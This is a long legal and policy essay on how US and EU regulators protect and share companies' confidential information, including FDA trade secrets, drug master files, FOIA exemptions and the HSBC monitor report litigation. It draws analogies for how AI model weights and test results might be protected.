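### How a court narrowed the definition of a trade secret

The requirement for a link to production comes from a dispute about the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. In the late 1970s the FDA let manufacturers sell the lenses while it studied their safety, and required them to report complications. In 1979 the Health Research Group of Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, asked for the results under FOIA. The FDA withheld many of the records as trade secrets, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions.

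The FDA was then using a broad definition, which covered almost any information that gave a business an advantage over competitors who lacked it. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC rejected this definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). Judge Harry Edwards, who wrote the opinion, gave three reasons:

- Nothing in the debates and reports that led to FOIA suggested that Congress wanted a broad definition.
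- FOIA's exemption for business secrets covers both trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If every useful business fact is a trade secret, the other category has nothing left in it. When the judges asked the government's lawyer for one example of information that would fall only into the other category, the lawyer could not give any.
- Courts had developed the broad definition for private disputes, such as those with employees who take secrets to a new job. It gave no weight to the public's interest in knowing whether a product is safe.

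Edwards held that a trade secret must relate directly to the productive process. The complication reports did not, so they were not trade secrets. Courts had until then almost universally accepted the broad meaning, according to the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004).

But the court let the FDA withhold most of the documents from the consumer group as confidential commercial information. It agreed that manufacturers had a commercial interest in their safety data, and that rivals could gain from reading the results of expensive research they had not paid for. The court sent seven documents back to the lower court for another look.

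The ruling still mattered, because trade secrets were exempt automatically, while withholding other commercial information had to be justified. At the time, this required showing that competitors were likely to do the company substantial harm by using the information, and harm from embarrassing publicity did not count. In 2019 the Supreme Court replaced this test with one that is easier to meet.

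Edwards confined the new definition to FOIA, but the FDA's regulation now uses nearly the same words. Other trade secret laws still define the term more broadly, as the law firm Skadden points out in *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018). The same document can therefore be a trade secret in a company's lawsuit against a former employee but only commercial information in the FDA's files.

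Model weights fit the narrow definition awkwardly. A developer could argue that they are a device for producing the answers it sells, but the closest thing in AI to a manufacturing process is the training method, and the weights are its product. They would almost certainly qualify as confidential commercial information. However, a criminal ban that covered only methods and processes, as section 301(j) does, might not protect them. A legislature that copied section 301(j) for AI would do better to name model weights explicitly.

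### When even the application is a secret

Competitors would like to know what a company is working on, even without the details. Under section 314.430 of its regulations, the FDA therefore will not reveal that a company has applied for approval until the agency sends a letter of approval or tentative approval, unless the application is already public knowledge (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). A similar rule covers applications to begin testing a drug on people, according to the legal reference site FindLaw.

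Many companies announce their own applications, often because investors want to know. Even then, the FDA releases no data from an application before approval, except that it may publish a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data if the public needs to consider a particular issue. The FDA has also begun to publish some of its rejection letters, which is hard to reconcile with keeping pending applications secret.

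Once the FDA approves a drug, it can release information on why it considered the drug safe and effective, and it may draw on a summary that every full application must include. But the FDA generally keeps manufacturing methods and exact formulas secret for as long as the company does.

An AI developer might want similar protection for an unreleased model. If a regulator announced that it was testing the model, competitors would learn roughly when to expect its release. A drawback of the drug rule is that outsiders cannot offer evidence about a product if they don't know the regulator is considering it.

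### A worked example: the drug master file

Sometimes the company applying for approval does not know the secret that the FDA needs. Suppose a chemical company has found a cheap way to purify the active ingredient in a blood-pressure drug, and sells the ingredient to two rival tablet makers. Each tablet maker needs FDA approval, and the FDA will want to know how the supplier makes the ingredient. But if the supplier tells the tablet makers, they might start making the ingredient themselves.

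The FDA's solution is the drug master file, in which the supplier describes its process. The supplier sends the file directly to the FDA, and the tablet makers' applications refer to it without revealing its contents. The law does not require anyone to create one. The rules are in section 314.420, which FindLaw reproduces. The FDA's guideline *Drug Master Files* (1989) explains the procedure, and its replacement is still a draft, according to the FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* page.

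First, the supplier submits the file with a signed statement that the file is up to date and that the supplier will follow the process it describes. The FDA checks that the file is complete enough to accept and gives it a number. The agency does not assess the chemistry at this stage.

The supplier then writes a letter of authorisation for each tablet maker and sends the tablet maker a copy to include in its application. The letter identifies the tablet maker, the product and the pages that the FDA may consult on the tablet maker's behalf. Until the FDA receives the letter, it may not use the file to support the application. In a presentation on master files, the FDA tells companies that it cannot even access a file without such a letter.

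FDA reviewers now read the supplier's file alongside the tablet maker's application. If they find that the purification process may leave a harmful impurity in the ingredient, they write to the supplier with the details. They tell the tablet maker only that the file needs more information, and on what general subject. When the supplier has answered, it sends the tablet maker a copy of its covering letter to show that it has responded.

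The FDA approves or rejects each application that relies on a master file, but not the file itself. If a second tablet maker applies later, the supplier can authorise it to rely on the same file, and neither tablet maker sees the supplier's manufacturing process.

The supplier's duties continue after approval. If it changes the process, it must notify every customer that has permission to refer to the file, since they may have to amend their own applications. The FDA also expects a yearly report listing the changes and the companies with permission. It can close a file that the supplier doesn't keep up to date.

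The FDA publishes a list of the drug master files it has received. According to the FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, there is also a list of active-ingredient files that have passed a completeness check and are ready for makers of generic drugs to cite. This helps suppliers find customers, and shows that a regulator can disclose which files it holds while keeping their contents secret.

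Its weakness is that the tablet maker sells a product it doesn't fully understand and has to trust the supplier and the FDA to notice a problem in the file. The FDA does not accept this for most biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, whose quality depends heavily on how companies make them. Applicants for these medicines generally cannot rely on someone else's master file for the medicine itself or its active ingredient. The FDA's 2024 rule, *Biologics License Applications and Master Files*, lets the makers of certain older products keep relying on one.

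A similar arrangement could be useful in AI, where many companies build products on models they do not own. A firm selling medical software could refer a regulator to a file in which the model's developer described the model's training data and safety tests. The firm would not see the file, and the developer would not have to explain the model separately to every customer. The developer could also leave out the weights, because a master file contains only what reviewers need to read.

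### How the European Medicines Agency compares

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines for the whole European Union, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise them. Companies file much the same scientific material as in the United States, in a format that both regulators accept. EU treaty law requires officials to keep business secrets confidential even after they leave their jobs.

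The EMA uses a single category, commercially confidential information, where the FDA uses two. Guidance it issued with national medicines regulators in 2012 defines this as information that is not public and whose disclosure may harm a company's legitimate economic interests. Manufacturing details usually qualify. Before the EMA publishes clinical reports, the company marks the passages it wants removed and has to justify each one. The EMA makes the final decision, so a company's mark is no more binding in Europe than in the United States.

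The EMA is more open than the FDA about pending applications. It regularly publishes a list of the medicines it is evaluating, with the active ingredient and the type of disease, whereas the FDA normally keeps an application's existence secret. Drug companies continue to apply in Europe, which suggests that they can tolerate this much openness.

Europe's version of the master file has two parts. The supplier shows its customer the "applicant's part", so the customer knows enough to take responsibility for the ingredient's quality. Only regulators see the "restricted part", which contains the valuable details of the manufacturing process. This partly addresses the weakness in the American system, but the supplier has to reveal more to its customer.

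### Who owns the secret

The largest difference from banking is that a drug company still owns its secrets after filing them. The FDA's disclosure policy refers to companies' "property rights" in their trade secrets and confidential information, and Butler writes that assets companies submit for review "remain their assets alone". Bank supervisors, by contrast, claim ownership of their examination reports.

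A drug company can therefore publish its formula, sell its manufacturing process or show its whole application to a possible buyer without asking the FDA. It can also publish the letters it receives from the FDA, including a rejection. But if the company makes a secret public, the FDA no longer has to protect it and may release it to anyone who asks.

The law can be more permissive with drug companies than with banks because a drug company that publishes its own process mainly harms itself, whereas a bank that publishes its rating can cast doubt on other banks. Section 331 does impose one restriction similar to those on banks, prohibiting companies from referring to FDA inspection reports in their advertising.

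A company still owns the records it submits to the FDA, but the agency's regulations don't let it withdraw them, and the FDA keeps them until its normal schedule allows disposal. Under the same rules, an AI developer could publish its weights or sell them to anyone, but it could not make the regulator return or delete its copy.

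## Can a freedom-of-information request force the secrets out?

A regulator that keeps copies of company secrets may have to justify withholding them from anyone who asks. To withhold a record under FOIA, a federal agency needs an exemption that covers it and, in most cases, a reason to expect harm from its release. Even then, the agency must consider releasing part of the record.

One request for a bank's secrets has gone through all these steps. In 2012 the Department of Justice charged HSBC with breaking laws on money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank reformed. HSBC also had to accept an independent monitor, whose January 2015 report ran to more than a thousand pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026). The monitor sent it to HSBC, the Justice Department, the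 Federal Reserve and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. BuzzFeed journalist Jason Leopold requested the report in July 2019, and he and BuzzFeed sued three months later because the department had not answered in time.

### Is it an agency record?

FOIA does not define an agency record, so courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). A document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Control means that the document came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. In a dispute, the agency must prove that the document is not an agency record.

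It makes no difference who wrote the document. Tax Analysts, a publisher, had asked the Justice Department for court rulings in tax cases. The department had to provide its copies even though judges had written the rulings and the courts already made them public. An outsider also wrote the HSBC report, and the department had a copy, so Leopold had no difficulty with this step.

The result is different if the agency never takes a copy. The Supreme Court case *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) concerned a long study of diabetes treatments, run by a private group of doctors with about $15 million in federal funding. The doctors reported that patients taking one common drug were more likely to die of heart disease. Other doctors doubted this and used FOIA to request the raw data, more than 55 million records.

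The agency that paid for the study had a right to see the data and to take permanent custody of it, but had never used that right. The Court held that FOIA covers records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. Ordering the agency to get the data would amount to making it create a record, which FOIA does not require. The FDA had relied on the published study when it proposed new warning labels, but this did not change the outcome.

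Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that agencies could now hide important steps in their decisions behind "technical niceties" about who owned the documents. He would have asked how important the data was to understanding the government's decision, and how closely the agency was involved in producing it.

*Forsham* does not settle whether an agency obtains a record by reviewing it in place. The Court said that an unused right of access does not count as obtaining a record, but it did not say what does. The FDA had audited the diabetes study and copied a small sample of the data. When a judge in separate proceedings ordered the FDA to produce all the study data it possessed, the agency handed over what its staff had copied, summarised or moved to government premises. An examiner's notes and copies are therefore easier to reach through FOIA than the files the examiner read.

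According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, the Act also covers records that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management. An agency therefore cannot avoid FOIA simply by storing its files with a contractor.

Conditions on a document's use can affect who controls it, but the leading cases concern Congress rather than companies. In one, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had written a document for a congressional committee. A lower court found that the committee controlled it, partly because the IRS was not free to use it as it wished. The D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, then limited the protection from disclosure to parts that would reveal what the committee had asked. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) may therefore still apply to a document that a company lends a regulator on condition that it is returned.

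### Exemption 8: bank examination records

Exemption 8 protects anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. Leopold and BuzzFeed eventually conceded that it covered the HSBC report.

The main ruling on how broad Exemption 8 is came in *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978). Consumers Union wanted records on whether banks were obeying a law about disclosing the cost of loans. These records had little to do with whether the banks were sound, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that Exemption 8 covered them. It said Congress had deliberately written a "particularly broad, all-inclusive" definition and judges should not narrow it.

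The court identified two purposes, which resemble the arguments for the bank examination privilege. The main one was to prevent unwarranted runs on banks, and the second was to keep banks cooperating with their supervisors. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright agreed with the outcome but doubted the second purpose, because the supervisor already had many ways to compel cooperation.

Later courts have applied the exemption to a wide range of records. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 8*, a guide for agencies, gives examples that include:

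- reports by state bank supervisors;
- analyses of consumers' complaints about banks;
- information that an agency receives in real time about a failing bank;
- records about banks that have already closed.

Federal judges in Washington, D.C., have let agencies use Exemption 8 to withhold purely factual material, while some judges elsewhere have refused. The exemption is therefore potentially broader than the bank examination privilege, which does not cover such material. One statutory exception applies when a bank failure causes a material loss to a deposit insurance fund. The agency's inspector general must then write a report, and the agency cannot use Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank from it.

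The exemption's main limit is that it applies only to financial institutions. Courts read that term broadly and have included investment advisers, stockbrokers and debt collectors, but an AI developer would not qualify just because a regulator examined it in a similar way. Information the OCC obtained about a bank's own AI model during an examination probably could be covered.

Congress can extend the exemption. In July 2010 it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, a separate secrecy provision. Critics said it was too broad, and Congress repealed it within three months, instead declaring that firms the SEC supervises count as financial institutions for Exemption 8. A similar declaration could cover AI developers, but it would bring AI files under a definition designed partly to prevent bank runs.

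### Exemption 4: trade secrets and business information

A regulator that can't use Exemption 8 will usually rely on Exemption 4 to protect company secrets. Exemption 4 covers two categories: trade secrets in the narrow sense, and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential" and that the government obtained from a person, which can be a company. Most disputes concern the second category.

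For 45 years, much of the argument was about what "confidential" meant. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential only if its release was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the company's competitive position. In 1992 the same court adopted an easier test for information that companies volunteered, under which it was confidential if they would customarily keep it from the public. A company that was legally required to submit its secrets could therefore get less protection than one that volunteered them.

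The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in 2019. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from customers using food stamps. After a trial, a judge found that releasing the figures could cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. The department told the shops it would not appeal, and a trade association called the Food Marketing Institute took over the case.

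Gorsuch (2019), in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, wrote for the majority that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and that nothing in the Act required proof of substantial competitive harm. The lower courts had taken that requirement largely from testimony at congressional hearings on an earlier bill that never became law. Three of the nine justices disagreed in part and would have dropped the old test but still required some harm, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

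The majority held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information loses protection if the government gives no assurance.

Under Justice Department guidance issued later in 2019, an assurance can be implied, and information can remain confidential without any assurance unless the agency indicated that it would publish the information. Courts do not have to follow this guidance, so a regulator that wants to protect companies' secrets would do better to give a written assurance before collecting them.

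### Safety reports and government test results

Confidential information must also be commercial or financial to be exempt from disclosure. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered whether the government could withhold the names of contractors involved in supplying drugs for executions. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, the court held that the information itself must have a commercial nature or function, and that commercial consequences alone are not enough.

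This could matter for reports on how a company manages risk. In the HSBC case, a judge accepted that the monitor's report was commercial because it contained extensive business information. But in 2021 a New York judge did not accept that details of Volkswagen's compliance programme were commercial, because the government had not shown that they were closely tied to information such as sales figures or profits. An AI developer's account of its safety procedures might face the same objection, and damage to the developer's reputation does not make such an account commercial.

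Exemption 4 also does not cover information that the government generates itself. Summaries of what a company supplied usually remain protected, but test results are harder to classify. In a 1969 case, a court decided that a government department's test results for hearing aids were the government's own information, because only the hearing aids had come from outside. But in 2004 another court held that inspectors' observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of raisins during plant visits did count as information obtained from the company.

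A government that tests an AI model could be in either position. The developer supplies the model, but officials may write the questions, run the tests and record the scores. Exemption 5 may protect officials' internal discussion of the results, but it does not automatically cover the scores. A developer worried that the scores might be released would want legislation that specifically protects them.

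### Would disclosure cause harm, and can the agency release part?

In 2016, Congress amended FOIA because it was concerned that agencies were overusing exemptions. Even when information fits an exemption, an agency may now withhold it only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The agency must also take reasonable steps to separate and release information that it cannot justify withholding.

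For Exemption 4, this brings back part of what *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist wanted FDA records about a drug for muscular dystrophy. The federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm was to the company's commercial or financial interests, and found the FDA's evidence of that harm sufficient. The agency did not have to meet the old test of substantial competitive harm.

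The HSBC case established that these duties also apply to Exemption 8. Judge Rudolph Contreras had let the Justice Department withhold the entire report because the exemption covered every page. On appeal, Rogers (2024), in *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice*, ruled that harm was a separate question. Even if an exemption covers a whole document, the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate and disclose without foreseeable harm.

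The monitor had already accepted that a redacted version of the report could be produced that would not harm his work. John Gleeson, the judge who oversaw HSBC's agreement with prosecutors, had ordered the release of a redacted version in 2016. Another court overturned that order for reasons unrelated to FOIA. Rogers held that the department had not explained how releasing each part would cause harm, and sent the case back to Contreras.

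Contreras then read the redacted report in private. In January 2026 he again allowed the department to withhold all of it, although he rejected most of its arguments for doing so.

| Harm the department predicted | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|
| Criminals would exploit HSBC's weaknesses | Reasonable, but further redactions would solve the problem |
| The public would lose confidence in HSBC | The department had not explained why this was still a risk a decade later |
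| Competitors would learn HSBC's business methods | Further redactions could remove any that remained |
| Bank staff would be less frank with future monitors | Justified withholding findings based on what staff had disclosed, but not routine passages |
| Foreign regulators would stop cooperating | Justified withholding the whole report |

The last argument succeeded because the predicted harm did not depend on what any particular page contained. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in a sworn statement that it had expected the whole report to stay confidential, and that it might refuse to share information with US regulators if outsiders could obtain it through American courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that releasing even a routine passage could have this effect.

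This reasoning could greatly weaken the duty to release part of a record. Any agency that exchanges files with foreign regulators, including one that shares AI test results, could make the same argument, but it would need evidence. Contreras had earlier refused to consider unsworn letters from other foreign regulators, so the UK statement was important.

Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed. In July 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) in support of the department. They argue that even partial release would lead banks and examiners to soften their discussions and avoid putting concerns in writing. The court had not scheduled a hearing when they filed.

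The duty to consider partial release has mattered in another case. The Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* summarises a June 2025 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that releasing records of internal discussions would obviously cause harm. The court still sent the case back because the government had not shown that it had released everything it reasonably could.

### Exemption 3: secrecy required by another law

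Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. FOIAdvocates gives tax returns and identifiable census data as examples. An agency's own regulations are not enough, and the statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or name particular types of information to withhold.

Congress added a condition in 2009, after concern that secrecy provisions in long bills were going largely unnoticed. A statute passed since then qualifies only if it specifically cites Exemption 3, which is section 552(b)(3) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An AI law that only told a regulator to keep developers' information confidential would not meet this condition.

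The citation is worth including because an agency that withholds information under Exemption 3 does not have to meet the harm test. The 2016 amendment, reproduced in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, does not require an agency to disclose anything that Exemption 3 protects. The agency only has to show that the other statute qualifies and covers the information, not predict what a competitor, criminal or foreign regulator would do with it.

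### How a company can stop a release

FOIA's exemptions mostly allow an agency to withhold information but do not themselves prohibit its release. This is a problem for a company if officials decide that publication would be useful or don't want to fight a lawsuit.

In the 1970s, Chrysler was a government contractor and had to report on its employment of women and minorities. When someone requested reports about one of its car plants, the government decided to release them. Chrysler sued, arguing that FOIA's exemptions prohibited the release.

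The Supreme Court disagreed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). FOIA lets an agency withhold exempt information but does not require it to, so it gives a company no right to prevent disclosure. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal many kinds of business information unless the law authorises them to. An official who breaks it faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

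The Court held that companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act either. But they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies. A court can then stop a release that would break the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA lawsuit, because the company is suing to keep the information secret.

In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. In practice, this means officials generally must withhold information that Exemption 4 alone would only permit them to withhold, unless another law allows its release. A regulation can allow release, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue that regulation. The Labor Department's disclosure rules failed this test in Chrysler's case.

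The 1987 ruling also held that the Trade Secrets Act does not qualify under Exemption 3. The Act might still help an agency avoid the harm test, which does not apply where the law prohibits disclosure. Judges have not treated this as settled, and the court in *Seife* still asked whether disclosure would harm the company.

A company can object to a request only if it knows about it. President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12600, also from 1987, requires agencies to have procedures, like the FDA's, for telling the company about a request and giving it time to object and then to sue. An agency that rejects an objection must explain why in writing.

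A company cannot enforce the executive order in court, though it may be able to enforce an agency's regulations. In a reverse-FOIA lawsuit, judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so a company that sent the agency a vague objection may find it hard to add better evidence later.

### How EU law differs

EU courts have been less willing to treat all of a regulator's files as secret. The leading case on financial supervisors concerned Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that defrauded its customers through a pyramid scheme. Ewald Baumeister, one of the investors, asked BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, for documents about the firm. BaFin refused to release some of them, citing its duty of professional secrecy under EU law.

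In *Baumeister* (case C-15/16, 2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that information is not confidential merely because it is in a supervisor's file. It must meet two conditions:

- it is not already public;
- its release would be likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the proper working of the supervisory system.

The Court also held that business secrets normally lose protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still an essential part of its own or someone else's commercial position. American courts have applied Exemption 8 to records about closed banks without any fixed time limit, although requesters can now argue for release based on a record's age under the 2016 harm test.

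The five-year rule covers only commercial sensitivity. A supervisor can keep older information secret for other reasons, such as protecting its methods. If lawmakers applied the rule to AI, a developer might struggle to show that a five-year-old model was still commercially essential. The rule would not address whether the model was still dangerous.

*Baumeister* concerned an investment firm, but EU banking law imposes a similar duty of secrecy. In *Buccioni*, decided three months later, a customer of a failed Italian bank wanted documents from the central bank so he could sue over his losses. The Court held that a supervisor may release even confidential information for such a lawsuit if the applicant gives precise and consistent evidence that the information is likely to be relevant. The authorities must first weigh the applicant's interest against the need for confidentiality.

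Drug companies have also failed to win automatic protection for whole documents. PTC Therapeutics submitted a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for Translarna, its medicine for a severe muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company requested the report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's equivalent of FOIA for its own institutions and agencies. The EMA decided to release most of it after removing details such as how the company measured the drug's concentration.

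PTC argued that the EMA should have presumed the entire report to be confidential. EU courts allow institutions to use such presumptions for some types of document, which saves them from examining every page. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (case C-175/18 P, 2020), the Court of Justice held that using a presumption is optional, so the EMA could examine the report and release what was not confidential. A company has to justify removing each passage, and the risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

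Regulation 1049/2001 also requires EU institutions to release commercially sensitive information if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's Exemptions 4 and 8 contain no such override, so an American requester cannot obtain a protected business secret just by showing that the public would benefit from seeing it.

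## Who else in government may see the information, and what may it be used for?

FOIA determines what the public can obtain. Prosecutors, congressional committees and other regulators use separate laws, which often let them see files that the public cannot. In both bank and drug regulation, the rules about who may receive a company's secrets are more detailed than the rules about what recipients may do with them.

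### Sharing between federal agencies

A bank's legal memo on lending discrimination keeps its privilege when the bank gives it to the OCC. The OCC does not waive that privilege if it then passes the memo to the Justice Department. Under section 1821(t) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1992, a "covered agency" does not waive any privilege by giving information to another covered agency or to any other federal agency. Covered agencies include the bank supervisors, the credit union regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

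Under section 1821(t), an agency does not waive a privilege by sharing information with another federal agency. The section does not authorise the sharing itself or limit what the recipient does with the information. It also does not cover transfers to state or foreign governments, but courts cannot infer from this omission that such transfers waive a privilege.

Some laws require supervisors to share information. Under section 1828b of the U.S. Code, which the legal site CounselStack reproduces, bank supervisors must give the antitrust authorities any data that those authorities consider necessary for reviewing a bank merger, unless another law prohibits it. The antitrust authorities must keep the data confidential. Before showing it to a third party, they must notify the supervisor, which can object.

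The limits on use largely disappear when a bank fails. The FDIC usually becomes the receiver, so it sells the bank's assets, pays creditors and may sue the former directors. The bank's supervisor must then give the receiver all its supervisory records, which the receiver may use "in any manner" it thinks appropriate. A law on AI model weights would need to cover a developer's bankruptcy too, because creditors might want to sell the weights.

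### Waiting periods in the OCC's proposal

The OCC's 2026 proposal would let a bank give confidential supervisory information (CSI) to another federal agency without the OCC's express approval. The bank would have to send the OCC a notice and a copy of the information, then wait to see whether it objected. The conditions would depend on the recipient:

- Federal Reserve: the information must be necessary for its statutory duties, and the OCC would have 15 days to object.
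- FDIC: it must have demanded the information for specified work, such as preparing for a bank's failure or setting deposit insurance charges. The OCC would again have 15 days.
- Other federal agencies: the agency must have demanded the information and agreed in writing not to disclose it. The OCC could enforce the agreement in court, and would have 30 days to object.

The period would start when the OCC acknowledged the notice, not when the bank sent it. The proposal does not let banks answer demands from state agencies in this way, but the OCC has asked whether it should.

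These waiting periods would not apply to the OCC's own sharing. The OCC could give CSI to any federal, state, tribal or foreign agency unless prohibited by law, and the proposal does not require it to consult the bank. The recipient could not pass the information on without authority. The OCC could also order government agencies to return or destroy misused CSI, though such an order would be harder to enforce against a federal department than against a bank.

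The FDIC's proposal would let senior officials disclose information for "good cause". Simpson Thacher explains that they would consider factors such as whether disclosure serves a legitimate law enforcement purpose and how the recipient intends to use the information.

### Prosecutors

Bank supervisors can refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department and send the evidence with the referral. The main limit on what the transferred evidence may be used for protects the bank's customers, not the bank.

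The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts how federal agencies share the financial records of individuals and small partnerships, but it does not cover a bank's own business plan. Before a supervisor sends protected records to prosecutors, an official must certify that they may be relevant to a federal crime and that the agency obtained them through supervision. The Justice Department may use them only for criminal cases and certain related civil actions, and must return them afterwards.

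The Act does not stop bank supervisors from sharing with each other. The OCC asked whether it could give the FDIC, as receiver, examination reports that contained customers' names. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion that it could, because Congress had made an exception for exchanges between the main bank supervisors.

The FDA can also use what it learns in one proceeding to support another. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the FDA had sent written questions to a company in a civil case over its products, and prosecutors later criminally charged two of its officers. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case only to gather evidence for a prosecution, or had not warned the company that it was considering one.

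### Congress

Laws that keep a regulator's files confidential usually make an exception for Congress. According to the U.S. Code, Section 301(j), which makes it a crime to reveal drug companies' manufacturing secrets, does not authorise the FDA to withhold those secrets from either house or from a committee with jurisdiction over the subject. The FDA's rules require the request to come from the chair of a committee or subcommittee. A member who wants a record for personal use or for a constituent has no more right to it than anyone else.

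Congress can also obtain confidential bank information. According to the legal reference site PolicyRisk, congressional committees and the head of the GAO keep their access to data that supervisors give the antitrust authorities. In July 2012, five months before HSBC's agreement with prosecutors, a Senate subcommittee published a report on the bank's weak defences against money laundering. The report quoted confidential letters from the OCC to the bank.

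A regulator can ask a committee to keep a secret but has little recourse if the committee publishes it, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative work. An AI law with the same exception as section 301(j) would let a committee ask for a copy of a model's weights, though its members would probably learn more from a briefing or a test report.

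### Foreign bank supervisors

Large banks operate in several countries, so their supervisors need to share information. Section 3109 of title 12 lets US banking agencies do this with foreign supervisors. According to PolicyRisk, the US agency must, where necessary, first obtain an agreement that the foreign supervisor will keep the information confidential as far as its own law allows. If the foreign supervisor's country has a broad freedom-of-information law, the agreement may give little protection.

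Section 3109 gives information coming into the United States more certain protection. A banking agency generally cannot be forced to disclose what a foreign regulator gave it under an agreement if that regulator has stated in writing, and in good faith, that publication would break its own country's law. The section qualifies under FOIA Exemption 3, so the harm test does not apply. The agency must still comply with requests from authorised congressional committees, and with court orders in cases that it or the US government brings.

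EU banking law sets a higher standard for sending information outside the EU. Under the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a national supervisor may agree to exchange information with a non-EU authority only if that authority's secrecy rules are at least equivalent to the EU's. If the information came from another EU country, the supervisor there must consent, and the recipient may use it only for the purposes that supervisor agreed to.

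### Who can receive a drug company's secrets

The FDA's sharing rules, in the eCFR, treat confidential commercial information and trade secrets differently.

| Recipient | Confidential commercial information | Trade secrets about manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Other federal agencies | Written agreement not to pass it on | Only where section 301(j) or a similar law allows |
| Contractors | Written agreement with security conditions | Same |
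| State and local officials | Written promise of confidentiality, plus the company's consent or a public health reason | Usually the company's written consent |
| Foreign regulators | Same as for state officials | Usually the company's written consent, or special certification of the foreign government |
| Congressional committees | On the chair's request | Same |

State officials whom the FDA has formally commissioned to work for it follow the same rules as FDA staff.

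Contractors face the most detailed conditions. The U.S. Code's *Confidential information* section lets the health department give company secrets to contractors who need them to do work for it. The FDA's regulations require a written agreement first. Where appropriate, the agreement must cover who has access, how the contractor stores and copies the data, whether it can hire subcontractors, and when it must destroy or return what it holds. It must also cover the use of time-shared computers, a 1970s arrangement in which several customers used one machine. An AI regulator that rented cloud computers to test a model would have a similar problem with shared machines.

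Contractors and outside advisers may use the information only in their work for the FDA. Other federal agencies that receive confidential commercial information must promise not to pass it on without the FDA's permission, but the rule that covers them does not restrict what they do with it internally.

### Why manufacturing secrets seldom go abroad without consent

Section 301(j) does not include foreign regulators among its permitted recipients. The FDA cannot create an exception by regulation, so it normally needs the company's express written permission to share a secret with them. This restriction also makes practical sense, because American prosecutors might be unable to charge a foreign official who leaked the secret.

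Companies often have a reason to let regulators exchange their files. Since 2019 the FDA has run Project Orbis, in which regulators from several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time. A company that agrees to the exchange may get approval sooner in those countries.

The FDA's regulations also let visiting scientists from other governments see trade secrets without the company's consent, if this is a necessary part of a joint review or training programme. The scientists must work on the FDA's premises, sign a confidentiality commitment and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and the FDA must keep physical control of the information. Regulators in different countries could examine an AI model in the same way, without each needing a copy.

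A newer exception, section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, lets the FDA share some trade secrets with foreign governments that have the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The FDA's commissioner must certify that a government meets these conditions and cannot delegate the decision. The FDA has certified Latvia's medicines agency and the UK's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, for example.

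The FDA may share only certain types of trade secret with a certified foreign government, and it decides whether to share them. As PolicyRisk explains, the foreign government must agree to keep the information secret until the drug's sponsor consents to its release or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency. For factory inspection records, it must also agree to use them only for civil regulatory purposes. This is one of the clearest purpose limits in either field, but it applies to foreign governments, not American ones.

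### Learning from one company's file while judging another

Regulators also use what they learn from one company when they supervise others. A bank examiner who has seen one bank manage a risk well will notice when another manages it badly, and supervisors sometimes examine several large banks on the same subject to compare them. Banking law does not generally prevent this.

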